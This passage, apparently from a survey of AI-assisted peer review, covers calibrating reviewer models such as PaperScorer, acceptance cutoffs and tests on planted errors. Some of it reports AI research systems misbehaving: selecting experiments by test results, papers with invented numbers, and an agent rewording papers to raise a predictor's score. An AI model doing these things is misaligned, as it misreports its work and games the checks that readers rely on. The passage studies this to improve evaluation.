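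*Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026) adds a third option between accepting and rejecting. It keeps a register that links each claim to its evidence and labels how well established the claim is. A check then allows, downgrades or blocks each claim. A promising result from a small trial can stay in the paper if the paper presents it as preliminary. In the running example, the system could downgrade the reported gains until someone had checked for leaked test questions. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) applies a narrower rule to its final papers, which may include only citations it has verified and numbers that trace back to its results.

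*Paper Pilot* (2026) leaves the decision to people. Its AI reviewers can point out gaps, check consistency and recommend changes, but only a person can approve a paper's validity, methods and evidence, or release it. This rule is meant to prevent one model from accepting a weak claim merely because another model produced a persuasive argument for it.

Gates make a decision easier to inspect, but they catch only the flaws their conditions test for. The successful workshop paper could have passed a gate that required a file of test results, but one that limited the measured overlap between training and test data would have stopped it.

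## Calibrating against real acceptance decisions

The AI Scientist's reviewer accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. Developers can correct such leniency by comparing a reviewer's verdicts with past decisions. They have to check ranking papers, choosing a cutoff and stating a probability separately, because a reviewer can do one of these well and the others badly.

### Ranking, cutoffs and probabilities

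A new cutoff can change the decisions without changing the ranking. In the earlier AUC example, the accepted papers scored 8 and 5, and the rejected ones 7, 4 and 3. A cutoff of 5 gets four of the five decisions right, and a cutoff of 6 gets three right. The AUC is 0.83 either way, because the order of the papers hasn't changed.

To tune a cutoff, a developer scores papers with known decisions, tries every cutoff and keeps the best one, which may be the one with the highest balanced accuracy or the one that accepts as many papers as the venue has room for. The developer then has to test the cutoff on other papers, because it partly fits chance patterns in the first sample.

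To know how sure to be about a particular paper, a committee needs a calibrated reviewer, meaning that the conference accepts about 70% of the papers to which the reviewer gives a 70% chance of acceptance. A ranking or a cutoff doesn't provide that probability, and a score of 8 out of 10 doesn't mean an 80% chance. The reviewer must also distinguish between papers. If a conference accepts 31% of submissions, a reviewer that gives every paper a 31% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

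### How PaperScorer learned from decisions

PaperScorer, built by Konan and colleagues, reads a paper and predicts whether the conference accepted it, without writing a review or scoring any criterion. Its main dataset has 24,888 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023, 2025 and 2026, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. The primary results come from 1,670 papers from 2025 and 2026 that were not used in training.

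A model can predict decisions without judging the papers if the files reveal the decisions. Konan and colleagues checked the 2022 papers on which the AI Scientist's developers had first tested their reviewer. Author names were visible on all the accepted papers and on only 0.6% of the rejected ones, because the accepted papers were final versions. For PaperScorer, they used anonymous versions from the end of the rebuttal period and removed names, affiliations, acknowledgments, code links and reference lists. They left out 2024 because only final versions of that year's accepted papers were public. Even with the names blanked out, the layouts of accepted and rejected papers differed enough for a model that looked at the pages to tell them apart.

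They also built a set of 83,656 papers from a public preprint server. They counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in the conference's proceedings, so some of the "rejected" papers may never have been submitted.

PaperScorer is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, a small open model that probably predates the public ICLR 2025 decisions. One version reads images of the pages and another reads the extracted text. After training, the model puts almost all its probability on the words "Accept" and "Reject", and the share on "Accept" is the paper's score.

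The training data for GPT-5.5, one of the models used for comparison, could have included the 2025 decisions. The model labeled 121 of 199 ICLR papers as recognized in at least one of several tests, but it judged only 58% of those correctly, compared with 65% of the rest, so memory doesn't seem to have improved its accuracy.

### Good rankings with bad cutoffs

The table shows results on the ICLR test papers, half of which the conference had accepted. Konan and colleagues tuned the cutoffs of the other systems on a small separate sample and used the tuned cutoff where it improved accuracy.

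| System | Input | AUC | Accuracy | Papers it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer | Page images | 0.736 | 68.3% | 51% |
| PaperScorer | Text | 0.721 | 66.0% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a coding agent | Both | 0.711 | 61.2% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | Page images | 0.692 | 63.4% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Page images | 0.690 | 65.1% | 34% |
| Jev | Text | 0.682 | 63.4% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Page images | 0.672 | 65.6% | 50% |
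| GPT-5.5, as a coding agent | Both | 0.667 | 55.3% | 10% |

The Claude agent ranked papers better than Gemini 3 Flash but made more wrong decisions, because it accepted only 27% of the papers. Gemini 3 Flash accepted almost every paper before tuning. With its new cutoff, it accepted half and was the most accurate of the general models.

Tuning can also overcorrect. GPT-5.5 at first rejected far more papers than it accepted, but with page images and a tuned cutoff it accepted 74%. A rating from 1 to 10 allows only a few cutoffs, so moving the cutoff by one point can change the decision on many papers.

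Changing the prompt is a cruder way to move the cutoff. With a standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 70% of the accepted papers and rejected 33% of the rejected ones. When Konan and colleagues told it to be critical, it accepted 26% of the accepted papers and rejected 76% of the rejected ones. Its accuracy stayed at about 51%, so the instruction made it harsher but no better at distinguishing accepted papers from rejected ones.

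Changing the acceptance cutoff cannot fix scores that rank papers badly. The version of PaperScorer trained on ICLR papers correctly identified only half of the accepted papers in the preprint set. A new cutoff raised that share above 88%, but the share of rejected papers correctly identified fell below 40%, and overall accuracy stayed the same. The version trained on the preprints was much more accurate on that set, at 77.5%, but reached only 60.7% on ICLR papers.

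PaperScorer has a small lead over the general models on ICLR papers. The 95% interval for its advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.4 to 7.3 percentage points. The general models were also not trained on conference decisions, and stronger ones have since appeared.

### Correcting the probabilities

Two corrections turn PaperScorer's raw output into a probability that a conference can use. Both work on the log-odds of acceptance, ℓ = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's predicted probability that a paper is accepted. The log-odds are 0 when *p* is 50%, positive above that and negative below.

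Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing the log-odds by a number τ, the temperature. A τ above 1 moves every probability toward 50%, and a τ below 1 moves it away from 50%. Developers choose the τ that makes the known decisions on a separate set of papers most probable. For PaperScorer with page images, the best value on ICLR papers was 1.25.

The other correction is for the base rate. PaperScorer learned from a set in which half the papers were accepted, so its probabilities assume even odds before it reads anything. If a venue accepts a share π of submissions, the odds before reading are π/(1 − π). By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading are the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the paper. Multiplying odds means adding log-odds, so the corrected probability is

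*p*′ = σ(ℓ/τ + log(π/(1 − π)))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds back into a probability.

Suppose the raw output is 80%. The log-odds are log 4 = 1.39, and dividing by 1.25 gives 1.11, or 75%. Konan and colleagues put ICLR's acceptance rate at 31%, which has log-odds of log(0.31/0.69) = −0.80. Adding this to 1.11 gives 0.31, or 58%.

| Raw output | After temperature scaling | At a 31% acceptance rate |
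|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 80% | 75% | 58% |
| 94% | 90% | 80% |

On a test set with ICLR's real mix of papers, the base-rate correction reduced the average gap between predicted and actual acceptance rates from 12.7 to 2.3 percentage points.

The correction assumes that accepted papers at the new venue resemble the accepted papers in the test set, and likewise for rejected papers. It also has to suit the model's raw probabilities. Jev's already reflect a low acceptance rate, so applying the correction to them would count the base rate twice.

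### From a balanced test to a thousand submissions

PaperScorer's 68% accuracy was measured on a balanced set, where it accepted 69.2% of the accepted papers and rejected 67.4% of the rejected ones. If those figures hold for 1,000 submissions to a real conference with the same 31% rate, the decisions would look like this:

| | Conference accepts (310) | Conference rejects (690) |
|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer accepts | 215 | 225 |
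| PaperScorer rejects | 95 | 465 |

PaperScorer's acceptances would be right 49% of the time (215 of 440) and its rejections 83% of the time (465 of 560). Konan and colleagues measured 47% and 82% on papers with the real ratio of accepted to rejected.

The acceptances are so unreliable partly because the cutoff is too low. Konan and colleagues kept the cutoff from the balanced set, a raw output of 50%. At ICLR's acceptance rate, that output corresponds to a 31% chance of acceptance, so PaperScorer accepts some papers whose estimated chance is below 50%. The base-rate correction changes the probabilities but not these decisions. A conference with room for 310 papers would have to raise the cutoff or take the 310 highest-scoring papers.

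At the real acceptance rate, PaperScorer's overall accuracy was 65.6%, slightly below the 69% from rejecting every paper. Konan and colleagues also gave PaperScorer's prediction to a Claude agent before it reviewed 500 papers, 30% of them accepted. The agent's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.6%, but PaperScorer alone scored 69.6% and rejecting every paper would have scored 70%.

### How accurate could a predictor be?

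Konan and colleagues derive their ceiling of about 80% from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Let *p* now be the chance that a randomly chosen committee would accept a particular paper. Two committees disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The average of *p* over all papers is the acceptance rate, which they take as 26%, and the average of 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the disagreement rate, 23%. The average of *p*² is therefore 0.26 − 0.23/2 = 0.145.

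These two averages don't determine how *p* varies between papers, so Konan and colleagues assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The curve that matches both averages has parameters of about 0.39 and 1.10. Under this curve, many papers are almost certain to be rejected and fewer are almost certain to be accepted.

An ideal predictor would have *p* for every paper but no information about which committee would read it. On a test set with the conference's acceptance rate, it should accept papers with *p* above 50%, and it would be right 83.3% of the time. A balanced test set has a larger share of accepted papers, so the predictor should accept papers with *p* above 26%, and it would be right 80.2% of the time.

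With the actual 2021 counts, the same calculation gives about 79% if withdrawn papers count as rejections and 76% if they are excluded. Huang estimates that two ICLR committees would disagree on 20 to 25% of papers, which would put the ceiling at roughly 80 to 85%.

Huang's method separates score differences between papers from score differences between reviewers of the same paper, then simulates two committees for each paper. Differences between papers account for 38% to 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year. The method probably understates disagreement because reviewers tend to converge during discussion, and it treats the resulting agreement as evidence about the paper. It also assumes that area chairs apply a fixed rule to the scores. When Huang made the area chairs' decisions partly random, the estimated disagreement for committees of four rose to 25.7%, close to the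 rate that NeurIPS measured.

Huang found no clear increase in disagreement from 2017 to 2025, although submissions grew about 24-fold. With simulated committees of two reviewers, disagreement seemed to rise by 0.62 percentage points a year. When Huang included withdrawn papers, the estimated rise fell to 0.21 points a year, which could easily be chance.

If the ceiling is near 80%, PaperScorer's 68% is about 60% of the way from random guessing to the ceiling. But the ceiling applies to predicting committee decisions. A reviewer that caught fatal flaws the committees missed would disagree with them more often and score lower.

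### What a predictor can learn without judging the research

A much simpler model comes close to PaperScorer. Konan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to features such as a paper's length, its references to figures and its topic words, and it predicted 61.1% of the ICLR decisions correctly. Length was by far the strongest sign of acceptance, followed by the number of sentences in the abstract and the variety of the vocabulary. Long sentences were the strongest sign of rejection.

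The simple model beats guessing by 11 percentage points, and PaperScorer beats it by 18. Length may indicate something valuable, since a longer paper may report more experiments. Length may also partly result from the review process, because the dataset uses versions that authors could expand in reply to reviewers. But the result shows that a model can do fairly well on this test without checking any claims.

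PaperScorer also loses little accuracy when much less of the text is readable. Konan and colleagues trained a version on one small image per paper, showing ten pages side by side. A similar model could read about 30% of the words in such an image, compared with 80% on full-size pages, yet PaperScorer's accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 66.1%. They suspect that PaperScorer relies partly on a paper's overall look, but they can't separate that effect from the effect of the text that remains readable.

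In another test, an AI agent rewrote sections of 30 accepted papers that the text version of PaperScorer had rated as borderline. The agent could change the presentation but not the results. Edits to the experiments and discussion changed the predicted probability of acceptance most, but style edits didn't raise it above 70%. A system that wrote papers to score well on PaperScorer could therefore raise its scores somewhat through better wording alone.

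There is some evidence that the score reflects more than appearance. Among 678 ICLR 2025 papers, it correlated with later citations at about 0.25, almost the same as the human review scores did. Even so, PaperScorer couldn't replace the validity check in the running example. It might give the paper with the suspected leak a high probability because it is long and polished, and it has no validity score that a committee could apply a veto to.

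### Borderline papers and new years

PaperScorer's accuracy varied widely around its average, depending on a paper's human ratings. It predicted decisions well for papers with very low or very high ratings, but did little better than chance on those with middling ratings. The general models were also near chance on papers with middling ratings. They recognized the lowest-rated papers but did badly on the highest-rated ones.

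Inconsistent committee decisions on borderline papers would produce this pattern. The pattern also limits how useful the predictions are, because a conference needs the least help with papers that its reviewers all liked or all disliked.

With page images, PaperScorer's accuracy also fell in the most recent year, from 70.9% on papers from 2025 to 66.5% on papers from 2026. When Konan and colleagues left the 2026 papers out of the training data, accuracy on those papers was only 62.6%. A conference that trains a predictor on past decisions will always lack training data from the year it is predicting, because those decisions haven't been made yet.

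ICLR 2026 cut its rebuttal process short, and reviewers could not raise their scores afterward. The average ratings of accepted and rejected papers were also closer together than in any other year in the dataset. Konan and colleagues say that accuracy dropped sharply for the other systems too, but their own figures show that it rose from 61% to 65% for GPT-5.5 with page images. The drop in PaperScorer's accuracy may therefore be partly due to changes in the patterns it had learned to detect, as well as to noisier decisions.

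### The same score can mean different things

Models can use the same rating scale very differently. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each rate 300 ICLR 2026 submissions from 0 to 10. The conference had chosen 100 for talks, accepted 100 as posters and rejected 100. The three groups covered similar topics.

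| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but unlike the human ratings, none reliably separated talks from posters. If the cutoff for acceptance were a rating of 6, the typical rejected paper would be accepted under Gemini's ratings but not under the other two models'. Averaging the ratings without adjusting for this difference would make the result depend on which models were on the panel.

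Human scores also mean different things in different research areas. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by topic and compared acceptance rates among papers with the same average rating. Among papers rated about 5, acceptance rates averaged 52.6% in the five topics with the highest rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest.

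These extremes exaggerate the typical difference. They combine six years with different standards, and the highest and lowest of 55 topics are bound to be extreme partly by chance. Within 2026 alone, the acceptance rates of two topics at the same rating differed by a median of 6.2 percentage points. Some of that difference is also chance, since two topics with 100 papers each and the same true rate of 50% would differ by a median of about 5 points. But when Xu and colleagues tested all topics together, knowing a paper's topic still improved predictions of its decision after they accounted for rating and year.

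They don't conclude that area chairs are unfair. Reviewers in one field may be more generous, and area chairs may rightly correct for that. But nobody records the correction, so an automated reviewer that applies one cutoff to the human ratings would miss it, while one trained on the decisions might copy an unjustified preference for fashionable topics.

A reviewer can also be calibrated overall but miscalibrated in every area. Suppose it gives a 70% chance of acceptance to the same number of papers in each of two areas, and the conference accepts 80% of them in one area and 60% in the other. The overall acceptance rate is 70%, as predicted, but the prediction is off by 10 percentage points in each area. Developers should check calibration within each area that has enough papers.

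### Setting the cutoff from the costs of errors

Once a reviewer gives reliable probabilities, the committee can set the cutoff according to how bad each kind of error is. The rule is the same as for papers with a suspected flaw. If *C*_FA is the cost of a false acceptance and *C*_FR the cost of a false rejection, the committee should accept a paper that deserves acceptance with probability *p* when

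*p* > *C*_FA / (*C*_FA + *C*_FR)

If a false acceptance does four times as much harm as a false rejection, the cutoff is 4/(4 + 1) = 80%. An automated scientist that builds its next experiments on accepted results might choose a ratio like this, because one false result can waste a lot of later work.

PaperScorer's own cutoff corresponds to a 31% chance of acceptance, which makes sense only if a false rejection is about 2.2 times as bad as a false acceptance. It does badly when false acceptances are much worse than false rejections. In the example with 1,000 submissions, it made 225 false acceptances and 95 false rejections. If false acceptances have a weight of 4 and false rejections a weight of 1, its weighted error is 4 × 225 + 95 = 995, compared with only 310 for rejecting everything. To meet the 80% cutoff that these weights imply, a paper would need a raw output of about 94% at ICLR's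 rate. Jev would accept nothing at this cutoff, because its calibrated probabilities never exceed about 60%.

The formula uses the probability that a paper deserves acceptance, while a model trained on conference decisions estimates the probability that a committee accepts it. Suppose committees accept 80% of deserving papers and 10% of undeserving ones. A paper with an 80% chance of deserving acceptance then has a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66% chance of being accepted. If the formula's cutoff is 80%, the cutoff for the model's output should therefore be 66%. A cutoff of 80% on the model's output would accept only papers that were certain to deserve it. Nobody knows the two acceptance rates in practice, so the right cutoff is uncertain even for a well-calibrated model.

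### Referring uncertain papers to people

A committee doesn't have to let the model decide every paper. Suppose that asking people to decide costs *C*_H per paper, counting both their time and their expected mistakes. Referral is worthwhile when this is less than both the expected cost of accepting the paper, (1 − *p*)*C*_FA, and that of rejecting it, *pC*_FR. That is the case when *p* lies between

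*C*_H / *C*_FR and 1 − *C*_H / *C*_FA

If a false rejection has a loss of 1, a false acceptance 4 and a human decision 0.2, the system should reject papers whose calibrated probability of acceptance is below 20%, accept those above 95% and refer the rest to a human. For PaperScorer at ICLR, these limits correspond to raw outputs of about 32% and 99%, so it would hardly ever accept a paper by itself.

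On the balanced ICLR test set, PaperScorer was at least 70% confident about a third of the papers and right about nearly 80% of those. Jev was that confident about only 6% of the papers. If PaperScorer's confident decisions split evenly between acceptances and rejections, its results for 1,000 submissions at ICLR's acceptance rate would be roughly as follows.

| | Papers | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
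| Confident acceptances | 129 | 46 (36%) |
| Confident rejections | 205 | 21 (10%) |
| Referred to people | 666 | – |

The rejections are much safer because most submissions are rejected. A conference that automated only rejections would spare people about a fifth of the decisions, but would wrongly reject 21 of its 310 deserving papers. Whether this is acceptable depends on what authors can do about a wrongful rejection. An appeal to a human reviewer would make the errors less serious, but would use up some of the saved time.

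People would still have to decide the borderline papers, on which committees often disagree. Referring these papers to a person doesn't remove that uncertainty, but it lets the person look for facts that a prediction can't take into account, such as whether test questions leaked into the training data.

### AI reviews beside human decisions

AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) states that "all decisions are left to humans" at AAAI-26, where papers received an AI review. The AI review was labeled as such and appeared alongside at least two human reviews. Area chairs and senior committee members could read it when they decided which papers should advance to the second phase. Those papers then received more human reviews, and their authors could reply to all the reviews, including the AI one. The AI review gave no score, so it needed no cutoff or calibration,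 but people had to judge how much its criticisms mattered.

Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for spotting technical errors, but respondents also found them more likely to overemphasize minor issues. The most common complaint about the AI reviews in the written comments was their poor judgment of novelty, significance and impact. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

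Of the reviewers and committee members who answered the survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper and 55.6% said it had not. The survey was voluntary, so the respondents may not be representative. Every paper in full review had an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group for testing whether AI reviews changed decisions.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at ICML 2026. It compared reviewers who were forbidden to use language models with reviewers who could use them to understand papers and polish their own text. The acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and the average scores were almost identical. But 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, which would have hidden part of any effect. The experiment also didn't test having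 AI criticize papers, because neither policy allowed that.

The medical journal *NEJM AI* uses AI reviews to save time. On its Fast Track, selected papers get AI reviews and a decision from the journal's editors. According to Scalene (2025), a newsletter about peer review, the journal's target at launch was to review these papers within seven days. Editors who handle only a few papers can check an AI reviewer's objections one by one, which is much harder for a conference with over 20,000 submissions.

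A venue that adds AI reviews to human ones may not gain much from using several models. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no counterpart in the human reviews. However, two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so a second AI review would probably add less than the first.

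## Testing each criterion against known answers

A reviewer can predict conference decisions well without being able to recognize a false result. Conferences accept some papers with errors and reject many sound papers that seem unoriginal or unimportant. Suppose a conference accepts 30 of 100 papers, and a tenth of the papers in each group have a fatal flaw. A perfect validity check would pass 27 of the accepted papers and fail 7 of the rejected ones. It would agree with the conference on only 34 papers, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing. A simple model that relies mainly on a paper's length does better.

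The AI Scientist's reviewer matches human committees on balanced accuracy, but it seems to miss most errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested the newer AI Scientist's reviewing method, running on a large open model, on 115 papers with one planted error each. The method mentioned 21% of the errors, and the best system in the comparison mentioned 27%.

When a system gives separate verdicts, developers can test the one on validity against known errors, the one on novelty against earlier papers, and the one on rigor against experts' assessments of the methods.

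### Errors that authors have confirmed

An author's admission is strong evidence that an error is real. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a collection of 83 papers from ten fields with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Of these errors, 32 led to retractions and 59 to corrections. Models read each paper's text and images and listed every error they could find, with its location.

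OpenAI's o3 did best, but it found only 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were on the list. The 6.1% may be too low, because a real error that nobody had acknowledged counted as a false alarm. Son and colleagues consider such cases very unlikely, based on expert review of some of the models' answers. Performance also depended heavily on the type of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures.

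These results are from early 2025, and newer systems do much better on the mathematical errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them. Google's tool, which runs on the same model, found 26. It divides a paper into segments, spends more computing power on the difficult ones, and merges the reports.

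The score of 26 out of 29 (90%) isn't comparable with o3's 21.1%, because the errors were of one type and the grading was more lenient. The test also gives no false alarm rate, though a survey of authors who tried an earlier version before submitting to two conferences gives some idea of it. Only 56% of respondents at STOC, a theory conference, and 65% at ICML called the feedback mostly or entirely factual. Yet 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML said the tool had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Jayaram and colleagues note that STOC's reviewers rarely check whole proofs, so many of these errors would probably have survived peer review.

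### Errors planted on purpose

Confirmed errors are scarce, so many researchers plant their own. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers, all newer than the models' training data. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. Each reviewer read three altered copies and one unaltered copy of every paper. The unaltered copies let the researchers count false alarms.

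The table shows the percentage of errors detected, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, runs code to check numbers, uses algebra software on equations, and reads the cited papers.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47, 53 | 80, 91 | 74, 78 | 82, 84 | 71, 77 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18, 58 | 80, 91 | 76, 91 | 73, 84 | 61, 81 |
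| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 27, 60 | 91, 87 | 71, 71 | 56, 76 | 61, 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 9, 13 | 56, 56 | 33, 40 | 49, 67 | 37, 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4, 0 | 13, 4 | 2, 11 | 27, 29 | 12, 11 |
| OpenReviewer-8B, trained on human reviews | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |

The last row supports the case against judging reviewers by how closely they resemble people. OpenReviewer was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews and found almost nothing. The prompt also matters greatly. When asked simply for a referee report, Claude Code just read the paper and found 29% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran scripts to check the numbers and found 61%.

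For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags raised on the unaltered papers were false alarms. Skepthical raised 205 flags on the 30 papers, and only about seven were clearly false. Many of the others were real but minor problems, so a rule that rejected a paper for any flag would reject nearly all the papers. A prompt change can also raise the false alarm rate while reducing the number of false flags. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5's false flags on the machine learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%.

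Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. The mathematics figures have a weakness, because Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's mathematics module to decide which of these flags were false. This may also bias the results in Skepthical's favor.

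The detection rate was similar for psychology papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. But GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors were correct. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors reported all their measures.

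### What code and logs add

Some flaws can't be detected from the paper alone. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined how the newer AI Scientist chooses which experiment to pursue. They gave it five candidates and reversed the test results, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test results. The system chose that candidate 49% of the time, but never chose it when the test results agreed with the training and validation results. Choosing by test results inflates the reported performance, but a reader who sees only the chosen experiment can't tell how it was chosen.

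Luo and colleagues then tested whether a model could detect four such flaws in AI-written projects. For each flaw they used 200 projects, half of which had it. The model read either the paper alone or the paper with its code and logs.

| Flaw | Detected, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Detected, with code and logs | False alarms, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
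| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of performance measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Overall accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing, when the model saw only the paper. Access to code and logs raised it to 74%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites later figures of 54% and 82% from Luo's team. The gain from code and logs was largest for leaked data, the suspected flaw in the running example. The researchers had planted the leaks by altering the code and logs, which may have made them easier to find than natural ones. On the other hand, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now well behind the best.

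Access to code doesn't prevent false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI auditor read scientific code eight times and flagged 88% of the defective samples, but also 69% of the correct ones. Some of the false alarms occurred because the auditor had the whole research problem as its task and objected that correct code for one step didn't solve the rest.

### Judging the criticisms one by one

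Experts can judge each criticism a reviewer makes instead of looking for known errors. In a May 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. They rated whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if that rating was above 0, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

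The AI reviewers could search the web and read the supplementary files and code, but not the published version of the paper or its reviews.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 1.39 | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human | 79% | 1.30 | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 97% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 97% | 53% |
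| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 90% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct points mattered more. A limit of five points per AI review may have helped them, since the human reviewers averaged about nine and could include minor ones. All the papers were eventually published, so the study can't show whether either group would have recognized a paper that deserved rejection.

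The mistakes matter for a veto because, if 14% of GPT-5.2's points are wrong and its errors are independent, a review with five points has a 53% chance of containing at least one wrong point. The experts' comments suggest which points to distrust. In 37 comments, they complained that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper. One AI reviewer said that a study of air pollution didn't correct for a known bias in its climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. This often made them exaggerate how serious a real gap was, much as Jin's AI reviewers called too many concerns decisive.

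In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to criticize only a paper's soundness. They collected 23,215 points from human and AI reviews of ICLR papers and had GPT-5.4 label a point as good if its premises were correct and it raised at least a moderate concern about a main claim. Only 27% qualified. The training rewarded the model both for making good points and for covering the points that GPT-5.4 had labeled good.

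In tests on 100 other papers, 47% of PaperCritic's points were good, and it covered 51% of the good points on the list. For Claude Opus 5, a much larger model, the figures were 29% and 74%. PaperCritic therefore raises fewer false or trivial objections but misses more real ones. A model produced the answer key, so these figures don't measure confirmed errors. Ryu and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of three experts on seven papers and found that it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. The test didn't include papers known to be sound, so it can't show how many sound papers a veto based on PaperCritic would reject.

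### Novelty: can a check find the earlier paper?

A known-answer test for novelty would give a checker already published ideas, reworded so that it can't rely on matching text. The checker should find the earlier paper. It should also judge ideas to be new if they were new when published, using a database that ends just before they appeared.

There is little evidence of this kind. In 2025 Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart evaluated the first version of the AI Scientist and found that it labeled several known ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a long-established way of training a model on small groups of examples. They blamed its reliance on simple keyword searches. They also found problems that a novelty check would not catch. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that five of the system's twelve experiments failed and that four of the seven resulting papers contained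 incorrect or invented numbers.

Newer methods use more of the literature, but the available tests measure something easier than whether a reviewer judges novelty correctly. *PRISM* takes each of a reviewer's comments about novelty, searches for related papers, and has a model judge whether their titles and abstracts support the comment. A score of 0.5 means the papers neither support nor contradict the comments, and 1 means full support. Human reviewers averaged 0.80, and two AI systems, CycleReviewer and DeepReview, averaged 0.79 and 0.77. A reviewer could score well with accurate but harmless comments and still miss the one earlier paper that shows the idea isn't new.

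Zubeldia and colleagues planted citation errors, which a reviewer can detect only by knowing or reading other papers. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 47% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical was required to download the cited papers, whereas Claude Code could have done so but never did. In machine learning, that requirement made no clear difference, apparently because the models already knew the literature. A novelty check should therefore require a search, especially in fields that models know less well.

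A low novelty score deserves much more trust when the checker cites a specific earlier paper with the same result than a 9 out of 10 does after an empty search. Anyone can compare the earlier paper with the submission, but a search that finds nothing may mean either that the idea is new or that the search was poor.

### Rigor: checklists learned from past reviews

Experts often disagree even about structured questions, so rigor can be harder to test than it seems from checklist items such as whether a paper reports repeated runs or describes its baselines. In 2020, Silvia Minozzi and colleagues had four raters apply RoB 2 to the same trials. Agreement on the overall rating was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI helper can't agree closely with experts who don't agree with each other, so developers should measure the experts' agreement first.

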